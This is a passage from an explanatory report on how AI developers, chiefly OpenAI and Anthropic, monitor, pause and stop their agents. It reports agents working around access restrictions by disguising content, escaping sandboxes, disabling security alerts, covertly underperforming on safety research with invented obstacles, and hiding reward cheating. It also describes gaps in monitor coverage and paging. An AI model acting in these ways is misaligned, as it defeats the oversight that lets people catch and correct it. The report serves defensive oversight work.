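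Sampling what the later stages discard takes much less time. Stage three drops about 380 runs a day. If people read 5% of those, they would spend about three hours a day and find a real case roughly every 47 days. A centre can also estimate recall by planting invented cases of straying and counting how many reach a person. With 100 planted cases and a true recall of 81%, the estimate would usually be within about eight percentage points of the true figure. The count has to cover the whole chain, because a case that stage one flags can still be dropped at stage two. The estimate's accuracy also depends on how closely the planted cases resemble real straying.

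### Should the monitor come from the same model family?

One reason to use a monitor from a different model family than the worker agent is to avoid shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. A monitor that shares the worker agent's blind spots may approve the actions they cause.

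A model can also judge its own work too leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions such as code changes, either in a fresh context or as a continuation of the conversation that produced them. In one setting, a monitor was five times more likely to approve a code change that followed planted instructions when it judged the change as a continuation. In another, the chance that a working change scored higher than a broken one fell from 99% in a fresh context to 89% in a continuation.

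This bias depends more on whether the work appears earlier in the monitor's own conversation than on whether the monitor and the agent come from the same model family. Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the code made little difference. A centre can therefore avoid most of the problem by showing the monitor the trajectory in a fresh context. It should also test the monitor on actions that the same model has just produced, because the bias often vanished when models rated stored examples from other models.

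Collusion is a more serious worry, because a model with goals of its own might decline to report another copy of itself. Khullar and colleagues describe earlier work on this possibility. They did not test for intent to collude, but they showed that a model can judge its own actions leniently without it.

Monitors built on models from different developers may still make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. However, forecasting is very different from reading agent trajectories, and some answers may have leaked into the training data. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even after adjusting for accuracy. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation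 Is Not Complementarity*, compared 24 monitors on sabotaged code and found that their individual skill mattered, but that combining monitors from different model families didn't measurably improve detection.

A developer also has practical reasons to choose a monitor from the same model family as the agent. It has access to its own models' activations and full reasoning, and it may not want to send confidential trajectories to a competitor.

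The best choice of monitor depends on which failures an organisation fears. For overeagerness and honest mistakes, the evidence favours the most skilled monitor available, whatever its model family. Tests of ordinary errors don't show which monitor works best against collusion, because none of the models in them collude. A second monitor from another family is a reasonable precaution against collusion, at least for a sample of runs or for the most dangerous permissions. Network logs and fixed rules may provide a more independent check than any second language model, because they don't rely on a model's judgement.

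### Who does what

The staged review needs several roles, and a centre can become much less useful if one person or AI system holds too many of them. The division below is one workable option.

| Role | Work | Powers | Powers it should not have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring agent | Reads runs and raises alerts | Trigger a pause that the centre has authorised in advance | Changing alert settings |
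| Investigating agent | Checks an alert against the trajectory and telemetry, and sets out the evidence | Close clear false alarms and pass on the rest | Resuming a run that a person paused |
| Responder | Decides what an alert means and acts on it | Pause, resume or end a run, and suspend credentials | Widening a boundary to make an alert go away |
| Boundary owner | Decides what agents may do with a particular system or set of data | Change the boundary and grant exceptions with an end date | Closing alerts about their own team's agents |
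| Independent reviewer | Samples closed alerts, exceptions and discarded runs | Read all records and report to senior management | Running the agents or the centre |

In the invented case of the invoicing agent, the boundary owner for the live billing system would be someone on the billing team. The engineer whose agent needed a database has an interest in getting the task done, so they shouldn't decide whether the agent may use the billing team's token.

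If the investigating agent does the work of stage three, it closes about 380 of the 409 cases it receives each day, and no person reads the closed cases unless a reviewer samples them. Pistillo and colleagues treat this as handing review over to AI. They warn that when AI output overwhelms human reviewers, the reviewers either approve it without proper scrutiny or give more of the reviewing to AI agents.

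*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on ordinary security centres, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work. In its account, AI systems handle large volumes of data and spot anomalies, while analysts understand the context, recognise threats unlike those in the AI's training, and take ethical responsibility. Better models may narrow the skill gap, but an organisation will still need someone accountable for the decisions.

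An agent's confidence is a poor guide to which cases people should see. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), where layers of AI agents check medical reasoning, agents often asked for a clinician's review even when they were highly confident. Most of the requests made with more than 90% confidence involved cases the system had rated as high or critical risk. This supports sending an alert about a centre's payroll database to a person even when the investigating agent is nearly certain that the alert is harmless.

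Good tools can reduce the ten minutes spent on each alert. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) gave eight people questions about long agent runs. Participants took 90 seconds per question, instead of 145, when the interface separated reasoning, tool calls and files. They were looking up facts, though, while a responder also has to judge whether the agent should have acted as it did, and keep doing that well over a shift.

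### The centre as a control loop

Safety engineers have a method for analysing this kind of division of work, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI systems. In this method, a controller keeps a process within safe limits. It receives information about the process, called feedback, from a sensor and acts on the process through an actuator. It also relies on a process model, which is its understanding of how the process behaves.

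In an operations centre's control loop, the worker agents are the process being controlled. Logs and monitoring agents form the sensor, the responder is the controller, and the pause command is the actuator. The responder also needs feedback on whether the pause worked. The responder's process model can be wrong, for example when everyone wrongly believes that the invoicing agent can reach only the staging database.

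The method distinguishes four ways in which control can go wrong, which the invoicing case can illustrate:

- The responder doesn't act when necessary, and closes the alert because the token is valid.
- The responder acts when it is harmful to do so, and pauses a well-behaved agent halfway through moving payment records.
- The responder acts at the wrong time, after the agent has already changed the billing tables.
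- The responder keeps up the action for the wrong length of time, and resumes the run before anyone has revoked the token.

Timing is especially hard when the process is much faster than its controller, as at PocketOS. Barrett and colleagues note that such a controller may have to act on predictions, which may be poor.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method and two related ones to a generic AI company whose coding agents work under staged monitoring. In one of the paper's scenarios, a stop command comes too late because the alert sat in a queue or the procedure for approving the stop took too long, which can happen without any component failing.

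They also describe how a sound design can decay:

- Staff remove alert rules that have never caught a real case, while exceptions to permissions pile up.
- A new worker model arrives overnight, but the monitors' settings still suit the old one.
- Agents write more and more of the tests and documentation against which reviewers judge later agent work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before its code and end up checking whether the code fits the explanation.

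The arithmetic above suggests that removing rules that haven't triggered recently is particularly risky. If a rule covers a kind of straying that happens twice a year, staff can learn almost nothing about its value from several months without a hit. They can test it with planted cases instead.

This is design reasoning, not observation. Carlucci and colleagues built their company from public documents, so they can't tell how often such decay occurs. Their account of it also assumes that no agent deliberately evades the controls. Barrett and colleagues worked through only the simple case of a human controlling a process that contains AI. They left out AI assistance for the controller and interactions among several agents, both of which an operations centre has.

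### Who may pause a run

Any responder on shift should be able to pause a single run without asking permission, because approval takes time and most pauses are reversible. Pausing every agent that uses a given model is a much larger decision, and a named person with a deputy should hold that power. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to a whole model after seeing new kinds of failure.

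Carlucci and colleagues found that AI developers' published frameworks and related sources mention the power to pause or restrict a model without saying who holds it. They name someone who can expand a model's internal deployment, but nobody who can reduce it. The companies may well have such people without saying so publicly.

Barrett and colleagues point out that controllers with the authority to shut a system down may see the need to do so and still hold back, because revenue or essential services depend on it. A centre can make the decision easier by agreeing in advance which signs justify a pause, so that the responder doesn't have to argue about lost revenue during an incident.

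Automatic pauses suit actions that are fast and potentially serious, if the pause is easy to undo. In the worked example, pausing every run flagged at stage one would interrupt about 20,000 harmless runs a day, while pausing only after stage two would interrupt about 400. Those runs could resume as soon as the investigating agent cleared them. A centre might still pause runs at stage one for a few dangerous actions, such as deleting backups.

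Responses that are hard to undo need a person's approval. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for automated response in security centres, lets software act alone at lower levels of risk but requires human approval for any high-stakes, irreversible change to the network. Under such a rule, software can suspend a credential on its own but needs approval to wipe a server.

Stopping an agent also means stopping whatever it has started. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call for systems that track every process an agent has delegated, so that an interruption reaches all of them. They also call for safe procedures for resuming work if the interruption was unnecessary. The runbook that Shvartsman would require for each agent could list the points at which the agent can stop without leaving a job half done.

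The centre has to decide beforehand what happens when no one answers an alert. For a serious alert, software could pause the run at once and call the responder, then a second responder after five minutes and the duty manager after fifteen. The run would stay paused until one of them decided what to do. For a lesser alert, the agent could continue with read-only access for an hour and then pause if nobody had looked. The exact times matter less than making sure that an unanswered alert never leaves a suspicious agent with all its permissions. A service that can't safely stop needs a fallback, such as handing the work to ordinary software or to staff.

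### Logs and alert settings beyond the agents' reach

An agent that can edit its logs or change alert settings can erase evidence that it did something it shouldn't have, or prevent an alert from being raised. An overeager agent might do this without intending to deceive anyone, for example by deleting log files to free disk space or turning off a check that keeps interrupting its task. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's acknowledgement that its internal coding agents can inspect the documentation and code of their safeguards, and might try to modify them.

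Worker agents should be able to add log entries but not change or delete them, and they should have no control over the systems that produce the telemetry. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a log in which each entry includes a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. This exposes tampering but doesn't prevent it, and anyone who controls the whole log could hide a change by recomputing every later hash. Comparing the log with a copy kept outside the agents' reach would reveal such a change. Hashes also can't reveal events that the system never recorded.

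The agents being monitored should not be able to read the alert settings or change them. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to adjust their behaviour to stay just below any fixed threshold they know of, for example by spreading out their transactions. They recommend changing the measures and keeping the exact triggers hidden. Responders and the independent reviewer still need to see the settings in order to check them.

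The software that runs the monitors could also be used to compromise them. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of November 2026. At a company that works this way, agents may write the monitoring code too. Changes to that code and to the alert settings should need approval from a person who doesn't depend on the change to get their own work done.

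### Independent overseers

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, goes further than separating roles inside one company. Tomašev and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any task humans routinely do, might first appear in a network of less capable agents that share the work. No single agent would then be the right thing to test or control. They propose four layers of defence: rules for the market in which agents deal with each other, safety standards for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and outside regulation.

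In the oversight layer, several independent bodies would have authority to monitor the agents, investigate incidents and intervene. Their staff could be certified professionals with suitable training, tools and clear escalation routes. Certified algorithmic overseers could help them cover more activity. Some automated systems might also be allowed to interrupt agents, because they can react faster than people. Tomašev and colleagues also want to protect the human overseers, since agents might manipulate them or overload them with information.

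The proposal does not specify what an overseer would have to do to earn a certificate. For an algorithmic overseer, a minimum test would measure recall and false alarm rate on cases its developer had never seen, and would be repeated whenever the overseer or the agents change. Independent overseers who can intervene need access to central infrastructure, and Tomašev and colleagues recognise that powerful people or the agents themselves might capture that infrastructure. They also say that the layers work well together only if their failures are largely uncorrelated, a condition that similar models may not meet.

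Outside reviewers already do some of this work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes assessors who work temporarily inside an AI company. They can examine which flags reach human reviewers, how quickly people respond, what the filters remove, and whether past reviews came soon enough to prevent harm. Their findings can quickly become outdated because companies keep changing their monitoring.

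Such reviews can also be expensive. After OpenAI's July 2026 incident, the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000. An organisation that wants regular outside review will probably need to limit most visits to a sample of closed alerts and discarded runs, and save full reconstructions for serious incidents.

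## Observation of a centre in use: OpenAI

OpenAI's internal monitoring is the most fully described example of a staged operations centre. The company published one account in March 2026 and a longer one in October, after rebuilding much of the system. Nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, directly or through the press, so it covers how the system works in more detail than how often it fails.

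### The first version, March 2026

OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* describes a monitor, built on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model, that reviewed the coding agents its employees used. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the monitor read the whole conversation after a session ended, including the agent's chain of thought, its tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes it assigned the session a category and a severity level, and sent suspicious cases to people for review. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the rest came mainly from custom or local setups.

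Over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, or about seven a day, which is few enough for a small team to read. Many of these alerts came from employees deliberately testing the system. No conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserved for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues a hidden plan.

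The absence of top-severity alerts is harder to interpret. If the monitor read ten million independent trajectories and raised no such alert, the true rate of such alerts is below about one in three million, with 95% confidence. The rate of scheming could be higher, because the monitor may miss some of it. If it recognised only a tenth of scheming, the limit on scheming would be ten times higher, about one in 330,000. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real traffic.

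OpenAI did have two partial checks on the monitor. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported through other channels, along with some that nobody had reported. This is a useful minimum, but employees mostly report what is easy to notice. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test where agents tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI noted that the test was in several respects easier than real work.

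One case shows why the monitor needed to see the whole trajectory. After an "Access is denied" error, an agent tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and assembled a piece of code in small steps so that no single step looked wrong. A check on individual tool calls could easily have missed this. The agent eventually settled on an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its standing instructions to the agent had encouraged the behaviour. Rewriting them made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

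### What the 99.9% left out

The March figure referred to coding agents that employees used. Diario TI reports that the July 2026 incident, in which agents broke out of a sandbox and into the AI platform Hugging Face, began in internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations. A company can therefore monitor almost all of one kind of work and none of another. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (October 2026) reports that METR's independent test found gaps in coverage. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

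OpenAI extended monitoring in steps. In August it required monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning runs that involved tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.) After concluding on 7 August that its GPT-6 Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company extended the requirement to every other use of Astra with tools.

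By late October the monitors covered all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also covered every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra, and most work by models that OpenAI ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking. In November OpenAI said it monitored frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools.

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring required about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the share varied considerably between workloads.

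### The four automated layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes four automated layers followed by a human response. The layers are numbered 0 to 3, from the cheapest to the most thorough.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI set to catch as many cases as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. Everything the probes flag goes to Layer 1. A random 5% of what they don't flag also goes there, because OpenAI is still studying whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

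The random sample has only a one-in-twenty chance of including any given piece of misconduct that the probes miss. An agent would have to misbehave in 14 separate pieces of traffic before the chance of sampling at least one passed 50%. The sample is more useful for measuring the probes than for catching individual cases. Each real case found in the sample suggests that the probes missed about 20 in all, so OpenAI can estimate their recall on live traffic. However, the estimate leaves out any misconduct that the later layers also fail to detect.

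Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip Layer 0 and go straight to Layer 1. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. This may mean that the probes would flag so much of this traffic that screening it first would save little.

Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. It has the same context that the agent had when it acted, so it reads the agent's explanations and tool results, which Anthropic removed from the input to its own check in Claude Code.

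For frontier reinforcement learning and Codex, this review happens at the end of each turn, when the agent stops and hands back control. Because one turn can involve a great deal of work, the review also happens whenever the agent summarises what it has done so far to make room in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. An agent could still act for a long time without reaching either point, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. If checks were exactly 30 minutes apart, an agent that strayed at a random moment would run for 15 minutes on average before the next one.

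Layer 2 is an agent that investigates the cases Layer 1 flags. It can read the available transcripts from all of the monitored agent's context windows, reconstruct the order of events, and write and run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. It can also look up the purpose of an evaluation, since breaking into a server may be the assigned task in a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents in which someone may need to step in, such as an agent escaping its sandbox or entering a system without authorisation. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. A single investigator with one threshold for both jobs would either page people about research findings or discard early signs of recurring unwanted behaviour.

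Layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs, other telemetry and information from earlier incidents. It applies to sensitive workloads, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning runs. The security investigator uses this evidence to decide whether to alert a person, while alignment reviewers compare reports from many cases to find serious failures and recurring patterns. For other workloads, which skip Layer 3, the security investigator in Layer 2 can alert people directly.

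In this sequence, a suspicion has to come from the agent's activations or transcript before telemetry can confirm or refute it. An escape that left no sign in either the activations or the transcript would be caught only if it triggered another alarm, such as a fixed rule on network traffic.

### When people are on call

High-priority security alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert, but only where paging is on. Diario TI reports that OpenAI does not page people around the clock for every workload because there are too many false alarms.

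| Workload | Probes (Layer 0) | Comparison with telemetry (Layer 3) | Paging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier reinforcement learning runs | Skipped | Yes | At any hour |
| Internal Codex traffic | Skipped | Yes | Off |
| Evaluations | Yes | Yes | Working hours |
| Less sensitive workloads | Yes | Skipped | Working hours |

Codex traffic receives one of the most thorough automated reviews, but its alerts don't page anyone. The response to alerts from evaluations depends on the time of day. If working hours cover 40 of the 168 hours in a week and agents stray equally often at all hours, about three-quarters of alerts will arrive outside working hours. The limit here is the monitors' precision, because a company can more easily buy them more computing power than wake the same engineers every night for false alarms.

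Some critical alerts automatically pause the affected workload while the investigation continues. For other cases, under its August rule, OpenAI expected the responsible teams to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. OpenAI's wording left that decision to people, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the process as halting immediately at that point. In October the company was still working on software that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. Until that software works, an agent may keep running until morning if an alert arrives at night and doesn't trigger an immediate pause.

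### Stopping a job

A decision to stop an agent is only useful if the organisation can carry it out. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that connects every research job that runs a model and can cut off the model's output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains the steps:

1. When a researcher starts a job, its code requests an identification number from Control Room. Any job that runs agents must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that it is safe enough to run.
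2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with that number. The engine then refuses the job's further requests.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because research code is decentralised and changes often, which makes it a poor place for a critical safeguard. The engines have fewer and more uniform paths to protect. Stopping the output can take up to 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores permissions to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

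If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers. This prevents an attacker from freeing an agent by disabling the system, but a simple fault can also stop research. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a news article in Russian, this arrangement first applied to frontier research, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. The company also checks continually for models that run outside Control Room, since the system can't stop a job that never sends it a permission request.

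Thirty-five seconds is short compared with the minutes that detection and review take, but it would not have saved the database at PocketOS, which an agent deleted in nine seconds. Control Room stops only the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying research process may continue without new model output, so a script the agent had already started could keep running. It adds that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room, how many false alerts led to stops, or any independent test results.

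### A replay and a live case

OpenAI has reported two tests of the expanded system's speed. In the first, it replayed the recorded behaviour of the July agents with the new monitors running. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after that point. OpenAI believes responders would have had enough time to interrupt the agents.

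The replay is good evidence that OpenAI repaired a particular weakness. The current monitors recognised the signs that the July agents left, and the alert passed quickly through the automated layers. If the replay had failed, OpenAI would have known its changes were inadequate. Any centre would benefit from keeping recordings of its incidents and replaying them whenever it changes a monitor or an alert setting.

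The replay is much weaker evidence about the next incident. OpenAI knew what had happened in July when it strengthened the monitors, it chose and ran the test itself, and no independent validation has been published. Recorded agents can't change their behaviour in response to new monitoring, as live ones might. One recording isn't enough to estimate recall, and it leaves the false alarm rate unknown, because a monitor that flagged every run would have passed. A stronger test would use incidents that an outside group had selected and kept from the monitors' builders, mixed with harmless runs that looked similar.

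The replay also doesn't cover what happens after the alert. The July incident began in evaluations, for which OpenAI now pages people only during working hours. Any 30-hour period in the middle of the week includes some working hours, but if the alert came at six on a Friday evening, the 30 hours would end at midnight on Saturday. Unless the alert triggered an automatic pause or someone happened to be watching, an early warning could still go unread until after the breach.

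The second test was a real incident during a training run in September. A model in an environment that should have been isolated exploited a configuration error to reach the internet through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. It contacted an external chatbot. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today reports that the run was still under way, so the responder could investigate it live. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened their containment. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

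This is better evidence than the replay, because the monitors and the responder were handling an unscripted incident. The 18 minutes cover only the time until a review began, and beginning a review doesn't stop an agent, so the full response took longer. The incident also happened in frontier training, the only workload for which someone can be paged at any hour. A similar escape during an evaluation at night might have gone unreviewed for much longer. A detection rate can't be calculated from one detected escape, because nobody knows how many others the monitors missed.

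### What the monitors find and miss

Monitoring of internal work has also revealed failures that involved no break-in. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that a user had told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. This was apparently a misunderstanding, but it had the same result as a deliberate attempt to avoid detection.

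OpenAI cautions that such observations depend on the work its agents happen to do and on what its monitors can detect. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, and when a safeguard blocks an action, researchers cannot see what the agent would have done next. The company's internal work reflects its researchers' habits, so the pattern of failures may differ at a bank or a hospital.

OpenAI looks for weaknesses in its monitors by testing them on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, auditing current traffic, and having testers try to defeat the system. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on two related models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of this advantage came from optimising the monitoring instructions for Sol. According to Diario TI, the October account gives no numerical detection rates,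 so outsiders can't calculate the recall of the whole chain.

The monitors failed to flag at least one kind of behaviour. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra sometimes did poor work on safety research without admitting it. It added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or it had caused itself. In a coding test with otherwise matched tasks, it met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was presented as safety research, and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work.

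In most of the original sessions, Astra's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and it was researchers who noticed the problem. The motive is uncertain. One explanation, from a discussion thezvi quotes, is that the model found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse openly. Detecting deliberate underperformance requires knowing how well the agent could have done. An escape from a sandbox leaves much clearer traces, so success in the July replay is weak evidence that the monitors would catch deliberately poor work.

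### Why flagged training samples keep their reward

In reinforcement learning, the score for an attempt is called its reward. When a monitor flags an attempt as misconduct, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in training.

The reason is that a penalty applies only to misconduct that the monitor detects. In an invented example, honest attempts at a hard task earn an average reward of 0.4. Cheating earns 1, minus a penalty of 1 if the monitor flags it. When the plan to cheat appears in the model's chain of thought, the monitor flags 90% of the cheating, so the average reward is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. When the plan doesn't appear there, the monitor flags only 20%, and the average rises to 0.8. Honest work earns more than open cheating, but hidden cheating earns the most, so training pushes the model towards it.

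In general, hidden cheating earns more than honest work whenever

R − pc > H

Here R is the reward for cheating, p is the chance that the monitor flags hidden cheating, c is the penalty, and H is the average reward for honest work. In the example, the penalty would have to exceed (1 − 0.4) / 0.2 = 3 before honest work earned more reward on average than cheating. If the model learned to hide its cheating so well that p fell to 1%, the penalty would have to exceed 60. Discarding flagged samples creates a similar problem, because the undetected cheating stays in training and still earns its reward.

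OpenAI observed this effect in its 2025 experiments. But leaving rewards unchanged means that a model still receives credit for cheating successfully. OpenAI has in effect accepted visible cheating to avoid hidden cheating, and it has to correct the behaviour by other means, such as closing the loophole in the task.

OpenAI also tracks flags throughout training and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. This could reintroduce a weaker form of the same pressure. If developers keep changing a run until the flags disappear, they may end up selecting a model that hides its misconduct better.

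The monitoring runs asynchronously, so training continues while the monitors investigate. This saves time, but a model may keep acting before anyone has reviewed what it did. The policy also does not guarantee that reasoning will stay informative. According to OpenAI, advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals.

### Monitoring for outside customers

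OpenAI runs a version of the system for customers who use its most capable models with tools. This version covers models above the critical cybersecurity threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI adapted the system to technical limits and privacy requirements, and its human reviewers do not routinely receive flagged cases.

Where the product supports it, the system can pause the conversation and show the user information to review. Business customers can also have it send automatic alerts to their own security teams. The customer therefore has to provide someone to respond. This arrangement suits overeager agents, because the user knows what the task was and has good reason to stop an agent that exceeds it. It is less useful to a small company that leaves an agent running overnight, since a pause may prevent further damage but nobody will investigate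 until morning.

Coverage also depends on how a customer's software connects to the models. OpenAI monitors requests with tools when they come through its Responses API, but not when they come through Chat Completions, another of its interfaces for developers. Agreements not to retain a customer's data can also leave the monitor with less context. Two companies that run the same model on the same task may therefore have very different protection, and each needs to check its own setup before relying on OpenAI's monitors.

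## Observation of other centres: Anthropic, Google, banks and contact centres

OpenAI's arrangement, in which software reviews almost everything and people read a small remainder, also appears at Anthropic and in a trial at Google DeepMind. It is harder to confirm outside the AI companies, because people in banking have mostly described their controls to reporters anonymously, and much of the public material on contact centres comes from companies that sell them software.

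### Two monitors at Anthropic

On Anthropic's main internal platform, which has about 30,000 agents, one monitor screens every action before it runs and another reviews the records afterwards. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the screening usually happens within seconds. One in every 47,000 decisions was a block, which came to at least 21,000 blocks in August, or nearly 700 a day.

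Even if every block was a mistake, the internal monitor wrongly stopped only about 0.002% of harmless actions, whereas Anthropic's check for Claude Code wrongly stopped 0.4% in testing. The difference may be because the internal monitor blocks only the clearest cases, or because its billion decisions include a great many trivial ones that no monitor would flag. If it blocks only clear cases, it probably lets more straying through, but the published figures don't include its recall.

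The later, offline review sends about 50 cases a week to people. Anthropic designed its monitoring to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

Fifty cases a week is about seven a day. OpenAI's first monitor also raised about seven moderate alerts a day, although the two companies' systems and workloads differ. This may be a coincidence, but if both companies set their thresholds so that a small team could keep up, the number of cases people read reflects the size of the team more than how much the agents stray.

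Anthropic also reported that in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of its research computing power, or 12% for research that AI carried out itself. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* adds that Anthropic counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. The figures cover all safety work, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's estimate that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches.

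### Evaluations and the real-time classifier

The 100% figure applies to one platform. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, acknowledges that the company's earlier work on containment and monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI had a similar gap in July. Both companies watched their employees' coding agents more closely than their security tests, in which they deliberately run models without the usual safeguards.

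After Claude models got into outside computer systems during such tests, Anthropic built a real-time classifier. It looks for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic's classifier ends a task before a person reviews the alert, so the person's speed matters less. Even if an alert waits until morning, as some of OpenAI's may, the task has already stopped. However, a false alarm throws away a legitimate run. Engineers can repeat a test, but stopping an agent halfway through moving payment records could do real damage. The classifier also has to tell an attack on the intended target of a security test from an attack on the test environment itself.

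Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and built a similar classifier for them, modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. OpenAI leaves rewards unchanged for the same reason. By the end of August, most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed paused until people could review them.

Anthropic also extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of frontier agents. It began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These controls would do part of what OpenAI's Control Room does.

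The company asked its outside testers to adopt similar monitoring. A monitor should follow the model's thinking, actions and network activity throughout a test, and should be told which targets and actions are in scope. If the model goes outside the scope, the monitor should end the test and alert a person. Testers should also write network limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements that the model has no access. If the sandbox allows access by mistake, a model that was told it has none may treat a real website as part of the simulation. An instruction would still apply, and the monitor could check whether the model followed it.

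### When people dismiss a correct alert

Anthropic has published some evidence on the human stage of review, though it concerns training environments rather than agents' actions. A training environment is a task that a model practises on, together with a way of scoring it. Some contain loopholes that let a model score well by cheating. Anthropic used automated tools to find these, and a person had to decide on each flag. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

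Reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' correct flags as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. It hasn't said how many flags were wrongly dismissed, but even a modest rate would matter in a staged centre. In the earlier three-stage example, 81% of real cases reached a person. If people wrongly dismissed one in five of those, the centre would act on only 65% of real cases.

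Staged review also works on old records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million stored transcripts, which Anthropic ran after a narrower search had missed an incident. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. Stage one passed on the same share in the invented example.

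### A trial at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has published less about its monitoring. Shah and Flynn (2026) report in *Securing the future of AI agents* that a prototype monitor reviewed a million coding tasks after the fact, and that most of the events it flagged came from agents misinterpreting a request or being overeager, not from hostile intent. They name coverage, recall and time to response as the measures that matter, but give no values for them.

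### Monitoring customers' agents without reading their data

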